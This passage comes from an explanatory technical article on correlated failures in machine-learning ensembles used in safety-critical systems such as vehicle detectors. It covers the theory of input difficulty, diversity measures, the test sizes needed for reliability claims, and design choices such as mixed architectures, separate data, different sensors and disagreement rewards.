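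*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes how Airbus used diverse software in its A320, A330 and A340 families. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping teams apart would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps to catch errors in the requirements. A mistake in the requirements affects every version, however differently the teams write their code.

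### What learned models have in common

For learned models, a run of the training program takes the place of a programmer. The difficulty of an input is the share of possible training runs that produce a model that gets it wrong. The results for 66 ImageNet classifiers studied by Mania and colleagues give a rough idea of how much difficulty varies between inputs. If we treat the models as equally accurate, their measured and expected rates of agreement imply that each is wrong on about 26% of images and that a typical pair is wrong together on about 18%. If their errors were independent, a pair would be wrong together on only about 7%. Some of these joint errors may be due to wrong labels in the test set, which count against every model that gives the right answer.

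Programmers in the 1986 experiment shared a specification. The members of an ensemble usually share much more, starting with their training data. Let $\theta_S(x)$ be the chance that a model trained on data set $S$ fails on $x$, and $\bar\theta(x)$ its average over the data sets that developers might have collected. Two models trained on separately collected data fail together with probability $p^2 + \mathrm{Var}\,\bar\theta(x)$. If they train on the same data, the probability becomes

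$$p^2 + \mathrm{Var}_x\,\bar\theta(x) + \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{Var}_S\,\theta_S(x)$$

The extra term measures how much the difficulty of an input depends on which data the developers collected. Suppose that half of all possible data sets contain enough snow scenes to learn from. A detector trained on one of these misses 2% of pedestrians in snow, and a detector trained on any other misses 80%, so the average miss rate is 41%. Two detectors both miss the same pedestrian 17% of the time on average if their training data was collected separately, and 32% of the time if they share the same training data.

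Wrong labels do the most damage when they follow a pattern. If annotators mislabel 2% of images at random, the members may largely ignore these errors or each memorise them with little effect on new inputs. But if the instructions tell annotators to label wheelchair users as cyclists, every member will learn to do that. A second team of annotators does not help if they get the same instructions. If the test labels also follow those instructions, the test will not count the joint failure as an error.

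Ensemble members that share a pre-trained network can all lose the same information. Suppose several detectors use the same pre-trained network to turn images into lists of numbers, and it produces almost the same numbers for a pedestrian in dark clothing as for an empty road at night. Whatever the developers train on top of it will struggle to tell the two apart. Similar architectures have a similar but weaker effect, because networks of similar design tend to learn the same patterns most easily. If they all learn to recognise the stripes of a crossing instead of the people on it, they will all miss people at roadworks, where there is no crossing.

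Inputs unlike anything in the training data are harder to predict. If the training data contain only upright lorries, all members may fail to recognise an overturned one. But the stress tests by D'Amour and colleagues suggest that they need not give the same wrong answer. Such disagreement is useful in a car that can slow down when its detectors disagree, but not in a system with no safe fallback. Eckhardt and Lee considered systems without a safe fallback and counted any wrong majority as a failure, whether or not its members gave the same wrong answer.

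### Measured correlations

*Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Sarna and Lin, 2025) provides evidence on these causes. Li, Sarna and Lin work for two insurers, Munich Re and Hartford Steam Boiler. Insurers have a direct interest in the question because many customers may suffer losses at once if their models share a weakness. The paper examines three kinds of sharing.

| Shared | Different | Data | Finding |
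|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Type of model | House prices | All correlations between errors were positive, and strongest between similar types of model |
| Training data | Type of model | CIFAR-10 photographs | Similar types correlated strongly, while convolutional networks correlated only weakly with other types |
| Training data | Language model | Financial news | Correlations were more widespread than for the photographs |
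| Training data, type of model and most inputs | One input variable left out | House prices | Moderate to strong correlations throughout |
| Pre-trained model | Task and training data | Four image sets and four text sets | Error rates rose and fell together across most tasks |

In the photograph experiment, the researchers trained simple models and small networks on 2,000 images and compared their errors on 500 others. Two convolutional networks made similar errors to each other, as did two decision-tree methods (random forest and XGBoost). The text experiment used eight language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, all fine-tuned on the same financial news. Li and colleagues attribute the wider correlations to the models' similar architecture. The results are consistent with that explanation, but the models may also have shared much of their pre-training text, and the experiment does not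 separate the two explanations.

In the experiment with missing inputs, eight XGBoost models predicted house prices, each trained without one of the eight input variables. The four models that lacked house age, number of rooms, population or number of households had the most similar errors. All four still had location and median income, which were the best predictors. Removing an input therefore adds little diversity if the remaining inputs still determine most of the prediction.

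The correlations for house prices are partly an artefact of defining error as the true price minus the predicted price. Some of the variation in prices cannot be predicted from the inputs, and this noise enters every model's error equally. If the noise has three times the variance of each model's own mistakes, two models with unrelated mistakes will have errors that correlate at 0.75, above the study's threshold of 0.7 for a strong correlation. The noise cannot explain why some pairs of models correlate more than others, so the finding about similar types of model stands.

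Unlike the other experiments, the one on shared pre-trained models tested whether a pre-trained model that led to many errors when fine-tuned for one task also did so when fine-tuned for another. This was true for images, where VGG networks led to fewer errors than ResNets on all four data sets. For text, the pattern held for three data sets about sentiment and emotion but was weaker for sorting news by subject. This is relevant to an insurer with customers in different industries, but it does not show that two members of an ensemble with the same pre-trained part fail on the same inputs, because the tasks had no inputs in common. The experiment also used only eight pre-trained models of each kind, so a correlation below about 0.71 could be chance.

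Li and colleagues chose not to optimise accuracy so that they would have more errors to compare, and they limit their conclusions to the models and data they used. Their results support the general pattern that models with more in common tend to make more similar errors, but the correlations they measured should not be used in a safety case for a well-trained detector.

### A classifier's score as a sign of difficulty

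With conventional software, developers can rarely tell how difficult an input is. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that a classifier's score can indicate this. They trained a network to score computer communication sessions near 1 if they were clean and near 0 if they were attacks. They treated intermediate scores, for example from 0.1 to 0.9, as a sign that a session was difficult, and used such scores to build an ensemble.

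Difficulty, in Eckhardt and Lee's sense, is the share of models that fail on an input. One model's score indicates difficulty only if other models tend to fail on the inputs the first is unsure about. Developers can check this by sorting test inputs by the first model's score and counting the errors of separately trained models in each group. Suppose the first model is unsure about 5% of inputs, and the other models fail on 30% of those and 1% of the rest. Their average error rate is 2.45%, so if they failed independently, two of them would both fail on 0.06% of inputs. The difference between the groups alone raises this to 0.46%, and variation in difficulty within each group may raise it further.

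The dangerous inputs are those on which all the models are confidently wrong. They have the highest possible difficulty, but their scores look like those of easy inputs. An example would be a wheelchair user whom every model has learned to label as a cyclist.

Retraining a model can also change which inputs are difficult for it. When Bloomfield and colleagues retrained their network on twice as much data, its accuracy on about 170,000 test sessions rose from 97.7% to 99%. But it got 784 sessions wrong that it had previously got right, nearly half of its remaining errors. They call these regression faults and warn that they could create new joint failures. For example, a camera network that had compensated for a weakness in a laser-based distance sensor might stop doing so after retraining. They had not observed this in their project but could not rule it out.

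### Drifting inputs and attackers

Eckhardt and Lee assume that inputs are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. If the distribution drifts, their formula still holds, but the numbers have to be recalculated for the new distribution. In the example with 10% difficult inputs, this would happen if winter raised their share to 30%.

| Share of difficult inputs | One version fails | Both fail | Both fail, if independent | Ratio |
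|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0109 | 0.0010 | 0.00012 | 8.4 |
| 30% | 0.0307 | 0.0030 | 0.00094 | 3.2 |
| 100% | 0.1000 | 0.0100 | 0.01000 | 1.0 |

Joint failures become three times as frequent, while the ratio of the joint failure rate to the rate expected under independence falls from 8.4 to 3.2. If all inputs are difficult, the versions fail independently, yet they fail together ten times as often as at the start. An assessor who applies an old ratio to new individual failure rates will therefore get the wrong joint failure rate, and a ratio close to 1 does not prove safety. More broadly, reliability always refers to a particular environment (Littlewood and colleagues). Drift may also bring untested inputs, whose difficulty is unknown.

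Successive inputs are often related too. For example, a car in a snowstorm receives thousands of difficult images in a row. This makes joint failures occur in bursts, although their average rate does not change if the overall mix of inputs stays the same. Bursts matter because a system that can tolerate one missed frame may not be able to tolerate fifty in a row.

An attacker breaks a more basic assumption, that inputs arrive without regard to which versions are running. An attacker who knows only which kinds of input are difficult can send only those, and in the example both versions then fail on 1% of inputs. An attacker who can test inputs on copies of both versions needs to find only one joint failure and can then reuse it without limit. Finding one takes about 1,000 attempts on average if inputs are drawn at random from the original mix. If the versions' failures were fully independent,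 it would take about 8,400, which a computer could still do easily.

Attackers of learned models rarely have to search at random, because they can follow the gradient of the loss. They also may not need access to every member of an ensemble. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues reported that images altered to fool one network often fooled others, including networks trained on different data. An attacker's success can therefore depend on how many of the inputs that defeat one member also defeat the rest, and average failure rates do not measure this. Version 20 of the anti-missile program was right on 99.9% of random inputs, but every input that defeated version 8 also defeated version 20.

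## How is ensemble diversity measured, and what does the measurement prove?

Assessors cannot tell from two models' separate error rates how often both fail on the same input. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), of the consultancy Adelard, give an example in their safety-case templates for autonomous systems. Two object detectors use different algorithms and cameras, and each has a recall of 0.85, meaning it finds 85% of the vehicles present. The template's sample claim is that both miss the same vehicle 2% of the time.

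This figure is 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225, rounded, so it assumes that the two detectors' misses are independent. From the recall figures alone, the joint miss rate could be anywhere from 0%, if the detectors never miss the same vehicle, to 15%, if they always miss the same ones. The evidence that Bloomfield and colleagues list for the claim includes an analysis demonstrating independence. They add in a footnote that the probability depends on conditions such as weather and time of day, and they advise using a worst-case figure if possible.

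### Four measures from one test

Suppose that assessors show both detectors the same $n$ = 1,000 vehicles. Each detector misses 150, and both miss 61.

| | Second detector finds it | Second detector misses it |
|---|---|---|
| First detector finds it | $a$ = 761 | $b$ = 89 |
| First detector misses it | $c$ = 89 | $d$ = 61 |

*Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles* (Kuncheva and Whitaker, 2003) compares ten measures. Four of them compare two members at a time and need only these counts.

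| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Joint failure rate | $d/n$ | 6.1% |
| Disagreement | $(b+c)/n$ | 17.8% |
| Failure correlation $\rho$ | $(ad-bc)/\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}$ | 0.30 |
| Yule's $Q$ | $(ad-bc)/(ad+bc)$ | 0.71 |

If the misses were independent, the expected number of joint misses would be 22.5, with a standard deviation of about 4. The actual number is more than nine standard deviations higher, so chance cannot explain it. The 95% confidence interval for the joint miss rate is about 4.6% to 7.6%, which rules out the 2% claim for these detectors.

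If the system reports a vehicle whenever either detector does, its miss rate is the joint failure rate. If it requires both to agree, it also misses the 178 vehicles that only one found, and its miss rate rises to 23.9%. Requiring agreement does reduce false alarms, which are not shown in the table.

Disagreement is harder to interpret because it depends on how many errors the members make. Two detectors that each miss 1% of vehicles, and never the same ones, disagree on only 2%. They are far better than the pair in the example, but ranking pairs by disagreement would put them last.

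The failure correlation is 0 for independent failures and 1 for identical ones. If two members each fail on a share $p$ of inputs, their joint failure rate is

$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

A correlation of 0.3 has a larger effect when the members are more reliable. It makes joint failures 2.7 times as frequent as they would be under independence when $p$ = 0.15, and about 300 times as frequent when $p$ = 0.001. When failures are rare, the joint failure rate is roughly $\rho p$, so at this correlation a second detector reduces the failure rate only by a factor of about three, however reliable both detectors are.

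Yule's $Q$ is also 0 for independent failures, but it is 1 whenever one member of a pair never fails alone. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, version 8 never failed without version 20, so $Q$ for the pair is 1, as it would be for two identical programs. Their failure correlation is only 0.59 because version 20 often failed alone.

### The error of an average

Some outputs, such as the distance to a vehicle, are not simply right or wrong. Let $f_1, \dots, f_M$ be the members' estimates, $\bar f$ their average and $y$ the right answer. Each member's error is $(f_i - \bar f) + (\bar f - y)$. Squaring this and averaging over the members gives

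$$\frac1M\sum_i (f_i-y)^2 = \frac1M\sum_i (f_i-\bar f)^2 + 2(\bar f-y)\,\frac1M\sum_i (f_i-\bar f) + (\bar f-y)^2$$

The middle term is zero, because deviations from an average cancel. What remains is

$$(\bar f-y)^2 = \frac1M\sum_i (f_i-y)^2 - \frac1M\sum_i (f_i-\bar f)^2$$

The squared error of the ensemble is therefore the mean squared error of its members minus their spread. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994) derived this result, including for weighted averages, in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning* and called the spread "ambiguity". The table shows three sets of estimates for a vehicle that is 20 metres away.

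| Estimates (m) | Average (m) | Mean squared error of members | Spread | Squared error of average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17, 21, 25 | 21 | 11.7 | 10.7 | 1 |
| 17, 21, 31 | 23 | 43.7 | 34.7 | 9 |
| 24, 25, 26 | 25 | 25.7 | 0.7 | 25 |

In the first set, the errors nearly cancel. Changing 25 to 31 more than triples the spread but makes the average less accurate, because the members' individual error grows even more. In the third set, the members agree closely and are all wrong.

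Developers can compute the spread without knowing the right answer, which makes it useful in service. The ensemble's squared error cannot be negative, so the spread is never larger than the members' mean squared error. A large spread therefore proves that some members have large errors, but a small spread does not prove that the members are accurate, as the third set shows. When Krogh and Vedelsby trained five small networks to imitate a square wave, spread and error were strongly but not perfectly correlated.

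Their formula holds only for squared error and an ordinary average. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, extended it to other losses $\ell$, including log-loss. The condition is that developers combine the members' outputs $q_i$ into the output $\bar q$ that has the lowest average loss to the members. Then

$$\ell(y,\bar q) = \frac1M\sum_i \ell(y,q_i) - \frac1M\sum_i \ell(\bar q,q_i)$$

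For log-loss, $\bar q$ is the geometric mean of the members' probabilities, rescaled to sum to 1. Suppose two classifiers in a two-class problem assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 to the true class. Their mean log-loss is 0.40. The combined probability is 0.75, which has a log-loss of 0.29, and the difference of 0.11 is the diversity term.

Averaging over possible training runs extends the classical account of bias and variance, so that expected loss equals noise plus average bias plus average variance minus diversity. More diversity therefore helps only if bias and variance together rise by less than diversity does. Wood and colleagues found that, in ensembles trained on handwritten digits, networks with 20 hidden units were more diverse than networks with 100, but their ensemble did worse because the individual networks were worse. They conclude that developers should not try to maximise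 diversity.

### Why votes need labelled tests

When answers are scored only as right or wrong, no measure of disagreement alone can determine how much voting helps. Suppose two of three detectors report a vehicle and the third does not. If there is a vehicle, one detector in three is wrong and the majority is right, so voting beats the average member. If there is no vehicle, two in three are wrong and so is the majority, so voting does worse than the average member. The detectors' outputs are the same in both cases. Wood and colleagues prove that this problem affects every rule for combining such answers, not only majority voting.

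### How well do diversity scores predict accuracy?

Kuncheva and Whitaker tested whether developers could use diversity scores to choose good ensembles. They first simulated answers from three, five or nine classifiers, each right about 60% or 70% of the time, and made every pair in an ensemble about equally dependent. In these ensembles, all ten diversity measures correlated almost perfectly with how much a majority vote improved on the best member. The rank correlations were at least 0.94, ignoring the sign because some measures fall as diversity rises.

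This result depended on the equal pairs. In the second experiment, Kuncheva and Whitaker listed all 563 possible ensembles of three classifiers that are each right on 18 of 30 inputs. The correlation with the vote's accuracy dropped to 0.51 for $Q$ and 0.52 for eight other measures. Coincident failure diversity, which is greatest when at most one member is wrong on each input, had the highest correlation, at 0.74.

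One of these ensembles votes correctly on only 17 inputs, one fewer than each member alone, although its average failure correlation of −0.06 should make it slightly better than an ensemble with independent failures. The correlations of the three pairs are 0.44, −0.39 and −0.25, so the average doesn't show that two members tend to fail on the same inputs. Those two fail together on eight inputs and outvote the third, which is right on all eight.

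The third experiment used real data on 569 breast-cancer patients. Kuncheva and Whitaker divided ten measurements into three groups in every way that met their size limits and trained one simple classifier on each group, which produced 14,700 ensembles. The correlations between the diversity measures and the majority vote's improvement over its best member ranged from only 0.17 to 0.38. Ensembles with a higher joint failure rate tended to improve slightly more, the opposite of the expected relationship, possibly because weak members leave more room for improvement.

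In the fourth experiment, with nine-member ensembles on speech sounds and artificial data, the average correlation between diversity and accuracy was between 0.08 and 0.30. The one exception was the joint failure rate of neural networks trained on random resamples of the speech data, which had a correlation of −0.95 with the accuracy of the vote. Shipp and Kuncheva had earlier found a reasonable correlation with majority votes only for joint failure and for a measure of how much input difficulty varies. They did not find this surprising, because both measures are indirectly connected to accuracy; for example, members that rarely fail also rarely fail together.

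Kuncheva and Whitaker still think developers are right to want diverse members, but they consider the problem of measuring diversity unsolved. Their results undermine any argument that an ensemble must be reliable because it has a high diversity score. Developers also do not need such an argument, because they need labelled test data to compute any of the ten measures and can use the same data to count how often the ensemble is wrong. The scores are more useful for finding out which members fail together.

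### Counting objects instead of images

Object detectors need different measures, because a detector can find one pedestrian and miss another in the same image. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, propose two metrics for several detectors used together. For each image $x$, let $O(x)$ contain every real object and every false detection by any detector. Let $E_i(x)$ contain the errors of detector $i$, which are its misses and its false detections. For a set $S$ of images, the metrics are

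$$\mathrm{Cov}_{OD} = 1-\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x\in S}\frac{|\bigcap_i E_i(x)|}{|O(x)|}, \qquad \mathrm{Cer}_{OD} = 1-\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x\in S}\frac{|\bigcup_i E_i(x)|}{|O(x)|}$$

An image with nothing in $O(x)$ counts as free of errors. The first metric, coverage, is the average share of items on which at least one detector is right. The second, certainty, is the average share of items on which all detectors are right. If two detectors both find a person, only one finds a bicycle, and neither finds a dog, that image has a coverage of 2/3 and a certainty of 1/3.

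For the 1,000 vehicles, coverage would be 93.9% and certainty 76.1% if there were no false detections and every image contained the same number of vehicles. The 17.8-point gap is the disagreement rate. Nagao and Machida argue that the reliability of any voting rule must lie between the two values. A vote cannot correct an error that all detectors make, and it does not discard a correct detection that they all make. A voting rule would reach the upper limit only if it always chose the right detector.

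Nagao and Machida tested the metrics in CARLA, a driving simulator, with 2,000 images from each of five cameras on the front of a car. In one series of systems, they fed images from more and more cameras into one detector, YOLOv8n. In the other, they fed the centre camera's images into more and more detectors of different designs. They also computed mean average precision (mAP), a standard score from 0 to 1 that falls with both missed objects and false detections. The table's mAP values are for a vote that keeps a detection if at least half of the versions make it.

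| System | Coverage | Certainty | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One camera, one detector | 0.806 | 0.806 | 0.522 |
| Three cameras | 0.867 | 0.739 | 0.402 |
| Five cameras | 0.903 | 0.687 | 0.374 |
| Three detectors | 0.932 | 0.700 | 0.560 |
| Five detectors | 0.956 | 0.628 | 0.559 |

Extra cameras raised coverage but lowered mAP. They were 30 or 60 centimetres to the side of the centre camera, whose view supplied the correct answers, so their detections often did not match those answers. The mAP values are also below the certainty values in every row. The two limits therefore apply to the share of items a vote gets right, and assessors cannot use them to predict mAP.

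Adding a detector never lowers coverage, because it cannot increase the number of errors that all detectors share. Coverage can rise even when the new detector finds no additional vehicles. Suppose two detectors find the same nine of ten vehicles in an image, so coverage is 0.90. A third detector finds the same nine but also reports 90 vehicles that do not exist. There are now 100 items, and all three detectors are wrong about only one, so coverage rises to 0.99, while certainty falls to 0.09. Nagao and Machida describe high coverage with low certainty as ideal, so a developer who follows that description also has to check each detector's false alarms.

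They then compared all 21 pairs and 35 trios of seven detectors. The trio with the highest coverage, 0.947, combined three different designs (RT-DETR, FCOS and SSD). Its mAP was at most 0.557 under any of three voting rules, while FCOS alone scored 0.570 and RetinaNet, another of the seven, scored 0.588. In this experiment, choosing the ensemble with the highest coverage would therefore have produced a worse score than using one good detector. The best mAP of any pair or trio was 0.593, only 0.005 above RetinaNet's.

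Across the 35 trios, the new metrics had the following correlations with mAP under the three voting rules.

| Metric | Keep what any detector reports | Keep what at least two report | Keep what all three report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Certainty | 0.12 | −0.10 | 0.47 |
| Coverage minus certainty | 0.34 | 0.40 | −0.05 |

These correlations are mostly stronger than those Kuncheva and Whitaker found on real data, but the studies measured different things. Kuncheva and Whitaker's breast-cancer experiment compared diversity with the improvement over the best member. Nagao and Machida compared it with the ensemble's score, which, like coverage, rises when the members are better. The difference between coverage and certainty, which comes closest to measuring disagreement alone, has weaker correlations. With 35 independent trios, a correlation below about 0.33 could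 be due to chance, and these trios are not independent because they are drawn from the same seven detectors.

Nagao and Machida also suggest a rule for choosing a third detector: pick the one with the lowest certainty when paired with each of the first two. Starting from FCOS and SSD, they show that adding RT-DETR raises coverage more than adding YOLOv11n, as the rule predicts. But YOLOv5n is a counterexample in their results. It has lower certainty than YOLOv11n with both FCOS and SSD, yet adding it gives lower coverage (0.937 instead of 0.941). Low certainty can mean that a detector makes more mistakes as well as that it is different. Nagao and Machida acknowledge that their evidence comes from one simulated data set and a limited set of models and voting rules.

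### How many tests does a claim need?

Suppose a developer claims that two detectors fail together on at most one input in 10,000. If the true joint failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no joint failure in $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that such a result leaves plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this chance is 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

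The claim therefore takes about 30,000 inputs without a joint failure, and more if the test plan allows for some.

| Joint failures in the test | Inputs needed to support one in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 63,000 |
| 3 | 78,000 |

Developers have to choose a row before testing, because extending the test after each failure gives them several chances to pass. A good system can easily fail the shortest test, which allows no joint failures in 30,000 inputs. If the system's true joint failure rate is one in 20,000, half the claimed limit, it has only a 22% chance of passing.

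Multiplying individual failure rates seems to require much less testing than measuring joint failures directly. A developer can estimate from 1,000 inputs that each of two detectors fails on about 1%, then multiply 0.01 by 0.01 to get a joint failure rate of one in 10,000. The same test will probably contain no joint failures, but this is weak evidence that the detectors fail independently. If their failure correlation were 0.1, joint failures would be about 11 times as frequent as claimed, and 1,000 inputs would still contain none about a third of the time.

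Measuring the correlation does not save much testing either. When failures are nearly independent, the standard error of $\rho$ is about $1/\sqrt n$, so estimating $\rho$ to within ±0.01 at 95% confidence takes about 38,000 inputs. That precision matters because even a correlation of 0.01 would double the joint failure rate of these detectors.

Another sample claim in the Adelard templates is that sensor failures "have been observed to be independent with 90% confidence". A test cannot establish exact independence, but it can bound how far the failures depart from it. Elsewhere, Bloomfield and colleagues ask for evidence of independence or, "as is more likely", bounds on the dependence. A bound on the joint failure rate would be easier to use in a safety case.

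### Unusual inputs

All these measures describe the mix of inputs in the test. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 vehicles appeared by day and 100 at night.

| | Vehicles | Missed by each detector | Missed by both | Expected if independent | Failure correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 900 | 90 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Night | 100 | 60 | 52 | 36 | 0.67 |
| Total | 1,000 | 150 | 61 | 22.5 | 0.30 |

An assessor who tested only by day would find that the misses were independent and that both detectors missed 1% of vehicles. At night they miss 52%. Testing on more daytime images would make the 1% estimate more precise, but the assessor still wouldn't learn the night-time rate.

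Diversity can disappear in this way because many errors on ordinary inputs may come from chance differences in each member's training, such as its random starting values, while errors on unusual inputs often come from gaps in the training data that the members share.

Bloomfield and colleagues calculate that a majority vote of five independent sensors, each with a recall of 0.9, has a recall of 0.991. They then consider two ways independence could fail. Rain makes all the sensors less accurate, but Bloomfield and colleagues expect the errors to be inconsistent and therefore likely to be noticed. If a type of object is missing from the training data, however, all the sensors may consistently fail to identify it, and the vote's recall for that type could be zero even if it is 0.991 for everything else. They offer no measurements for either case, and their expectation about rain may be too optimistic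 for cameras that all miss the same distant pedestrian.

Two detectors can get through a test on 30,000 ordinary inputs without a joint failure and still both miss every overturned lorry, as long as overturned lorries make up no more than about one input in 10,000. To rule this out, assessors have to collect images of overturned lorries and count joint misses on them separately. If they test 300 independent examples and find no joint miss, they can claim with 95% confidence that the detectors jointly miss at most 1% of overturned lorries like those in the test.

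## Which design choices make an ensemble fail less often?

Developers can reduce joint failures only by making the members differ in something that causes those failures. If the training data contain no overturned lorries, for example, giving each member different random starting weights will not help any of them recognise one. The table lists five ways to make members differ and what the members still share under each.

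| What differs between members | What they still share |
|---|---|
| Random starting weights and order of the training examples | Training data, labels, architecture and sensor |
| Random samples from one training set | Gaps and systematic labelling mistakes in that set, architecture and sensor |
| Architecture | Training data, labels and sensor |
| Separately collected training data | Labelling instructions and sensor, and usually architecture |
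| Sensor | Requirements, and conditions such as heavy snow that affect several sensors |

### Random starting weights and resampled data

A deep ensemble is several copies of one network. Developers train each copy on all the data, but with different random starting weights and a different order of examples. They then average the copies' predicted probabilities. In 2017 Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tried ensembles of 5 to 15 members. Five members did significantly better than one, and more than ten added little, according to *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles for industrial image classification* (2024).

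A short calculation shows why. If each member's estimate has a random error of variance $v$, and the errors of any two members have a correlation of $\rho$, the error of the average of $M$ members has variance

$$\rho v + \frac{(1-\rho)\,v}{M}$$

Extra members shrink only the second term. Five members remove 80% of it, ten remove 90% and fifteen remove 93%. The first term and any bias the members share stay the same however many members there are.

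Fort and colleagues suggested in 2019 that random starting weights help an ensemble because they lead training runs to different regions of low loss, where the networks make different predictions. Many methods that vary a single trained network stay within one such region.

Bagging, which Breiman introduced in 1996, gives each member its own random sample of the training data, drawn with replacement. A sample as large as the original set contains about 63% of the distinct examples. Bagging works well for decision trees, which change a lot when their data change. Earlier studies cited in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2023) found that it usually makes ensembles of deep networks worse. One likely reason is that each member trains without over a third of the examples, while the random starting weights already provide some diversity.

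### Different architectures

Abe and colleagues also tested ensembles that mix architectures. They formed 1,050 for CIFAR-10 and 427 for ImageNet, each with four networks of similar performance. These were generally slightly better than single-architecture ensembles whose members were equally good, but the quality of the members mattered much more. The best ensembles combined the best networks, even though those networks made nearly identical predictions. This was also true on images from other sources.

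Averages over ordinary images may hide a benefit on unusual ones. In *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity*, Rosales, Munoz and Paulitsch (2023) looked for such a benefit by adding lines, water drops and other obstructions to ImageNet photographs. They first compared individual models, including convolutional networks and transformers (which process an image as a set of patches).

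| Model | Type | Parameters (millions) | Accuracy, ordinary images (%) | Accuracy, images with lines (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Convolutional | 25.6 | 75.9 | 35.0 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | Convolutional, found by automated search | 66.3 | 74.8 | 51.1 |
| ResNeXt101 | Convolutional | 83.4 | 82.9 | 51.9 |
| Swin tiny | Transformer | 28.3 | 81.3 | 55.3 |
| DeiT-base | Transformer | 87.3 | 83.3 | 64.1 |

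ResNet50 and EfficientNet-B7 are about equally accurate on ordinary images but 16 points apart on images with lines. The smallest transformer does better on those images than a convolutional network three times its size. Rosales and colleagues conclude that architecture matters more for resilience than size or accuracy on ordinary images. But the models' developers also trained them differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of architecture.

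They then formed all 364 possible trios from 14 models and compared each trio with its best member. When the members' scores were averaged, trios that disagreed more tended to improve less on their best member. A new measure records how much the members differ in which pixels influence their answers, and trios with more of this diversity tended to improve more. On corrupted images, however, the members' average accuracy was a better guide to improvement than either measure of diversity.

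When Rosales and colleagues used majority voting instead of averaging, most three-member ensembles did worse than their best member. This can happen even if the members' errors are independent. If three members answer a yes-or-no question correctly 90%, 70% and 70% of the time, the majority is right only 86.8% of the time, because the two weaker members can outvote the best one.

Different layouts also add little if the networks have too much else in common. Rosales and colleagues took 11 networks of different widths and depths from a single large network with shared weights and combined them into 165 trios. The trios improved on their best members by less than 0.04%. In Nagao and Machida's later driving simulations, the detectors had more varied designs, but the best pair or trio still barely outperformed the best single detector.

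Mixed architectures may be more useful for noticing errors than for correcting them. Rosales and colleagues measured how widely the members' answers varied on misclassified images with lines, using a scale where 0 means all members give the same answer. A trio of different architectures scored 0.77, compared with 0.69 for three ResNet50 networks trained to disagree.

### Different training data and sensors

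Abe and colleagues reviewed earlier work and found that extra diversity significantly improved ensembles of large networks only when the developers had additional training data. This fits the theory of difficulty, in which members that share a training set also share its gaps. However, collecting a second data set is expensive.

A different sensor can supply information that no neural network could extract from camera images, such as the distance to an unlit object at night. The experimental golf cart in the TIGARS project measured distance with both a stereo camera and a lidar, which uses laser light. Two measurements cannot form a majority when they disagree. The cart relied more on the lidar and used the camera as a check, which Bloomfield and colleagues note weakens the benefit of diversity.

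Several sensors help little if the system combines their results badly. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, give the example of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. It had cameras, radar and lidar. The radar detected the woman, who was pushing a bicycle, 5.6 seconds before impact and classified her as a vehicle. The lidar's classification then switched repeatedly between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", so the car never determined where she was heading. Developers now use better ways to combine sensor results, but Bloomfield and Rushby say that nobody knows how to provide assurance for them.

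### Rewarding disagreement during training

Developers can try to create diversity directly by adding a reward for disagreement to the training loss:

$$\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\ell(f_i(x),y) - \lambda\,D\big(f_1(x),\dots,f_M(x)\big)$$

Here $D$ measures how much the members' outputs differ and $\lambda$ sets the size of the reward. A negative $\lambda$ penalises disagreement.

Abe and colleagues trained 574 ensembles in this way, using four versions of the reward and both small and large networks. Rewarding disagreement improved 73% of 86 ensembles of small networks. It worsened 61% of 134 ensembles of large networks and had no significant effect on another 29%. On ImageNet, an ensemble of three ResNet-18 networks reached 71.5% accuracy without a reward, 71.1% with a moderate one and 70.2% with a strong one. Penalising disagreement did no harm in 74% of 149 experiments with large networks.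 Results were similar on the new CIFAR-10 images that Recht and colleagues collected.

Large networks classify most inputs correctly and confidently. If three members each give the true class a probability of 0.98, none can go much higher, so they can disagree substantially only if at least one goes lower. One might drop to 0.68, which lowers the average to 0.88. Rewarding disagreement would be harmless if it affected only inputs that the ensemble would otherwise get wrong, but developers cannot identify those in advance. Abe and colleagues found that an ordinary ensemble correctly classified most of the test images on which the reward increased disagreement.

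Small networks make more mistakes and are less confident, so disagreement among members can correct more errors. Estimates of a quantity such as distance have no upper limit of this kind, and one member's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. Consistent with this explanation, Abe and colleagues found that ensembles of large networks could benefit from the reward for disagreement when they estimated quantities instead of choosing classes.

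### Members whose errors cancel only in training

*Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues, 2023) reports that ensembles were more accurate when their members were trained separately than when they were trained together to minimise the error of their combined output, even though that error is what matters in service. On ImageNet, five separately trained ResNet-18 networks reached 68.1% accuracy, while five jointly trained ones reached 62.7%. Joint training was worse for all eight designs tested, by between 4.2 and 13.6 percentage points.

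To find out why, they used a training loss that moves gradually from one method to the other:

$$(1-\beta)\,\bar\ell + \beta\,\ell_{\text{ens}}$$

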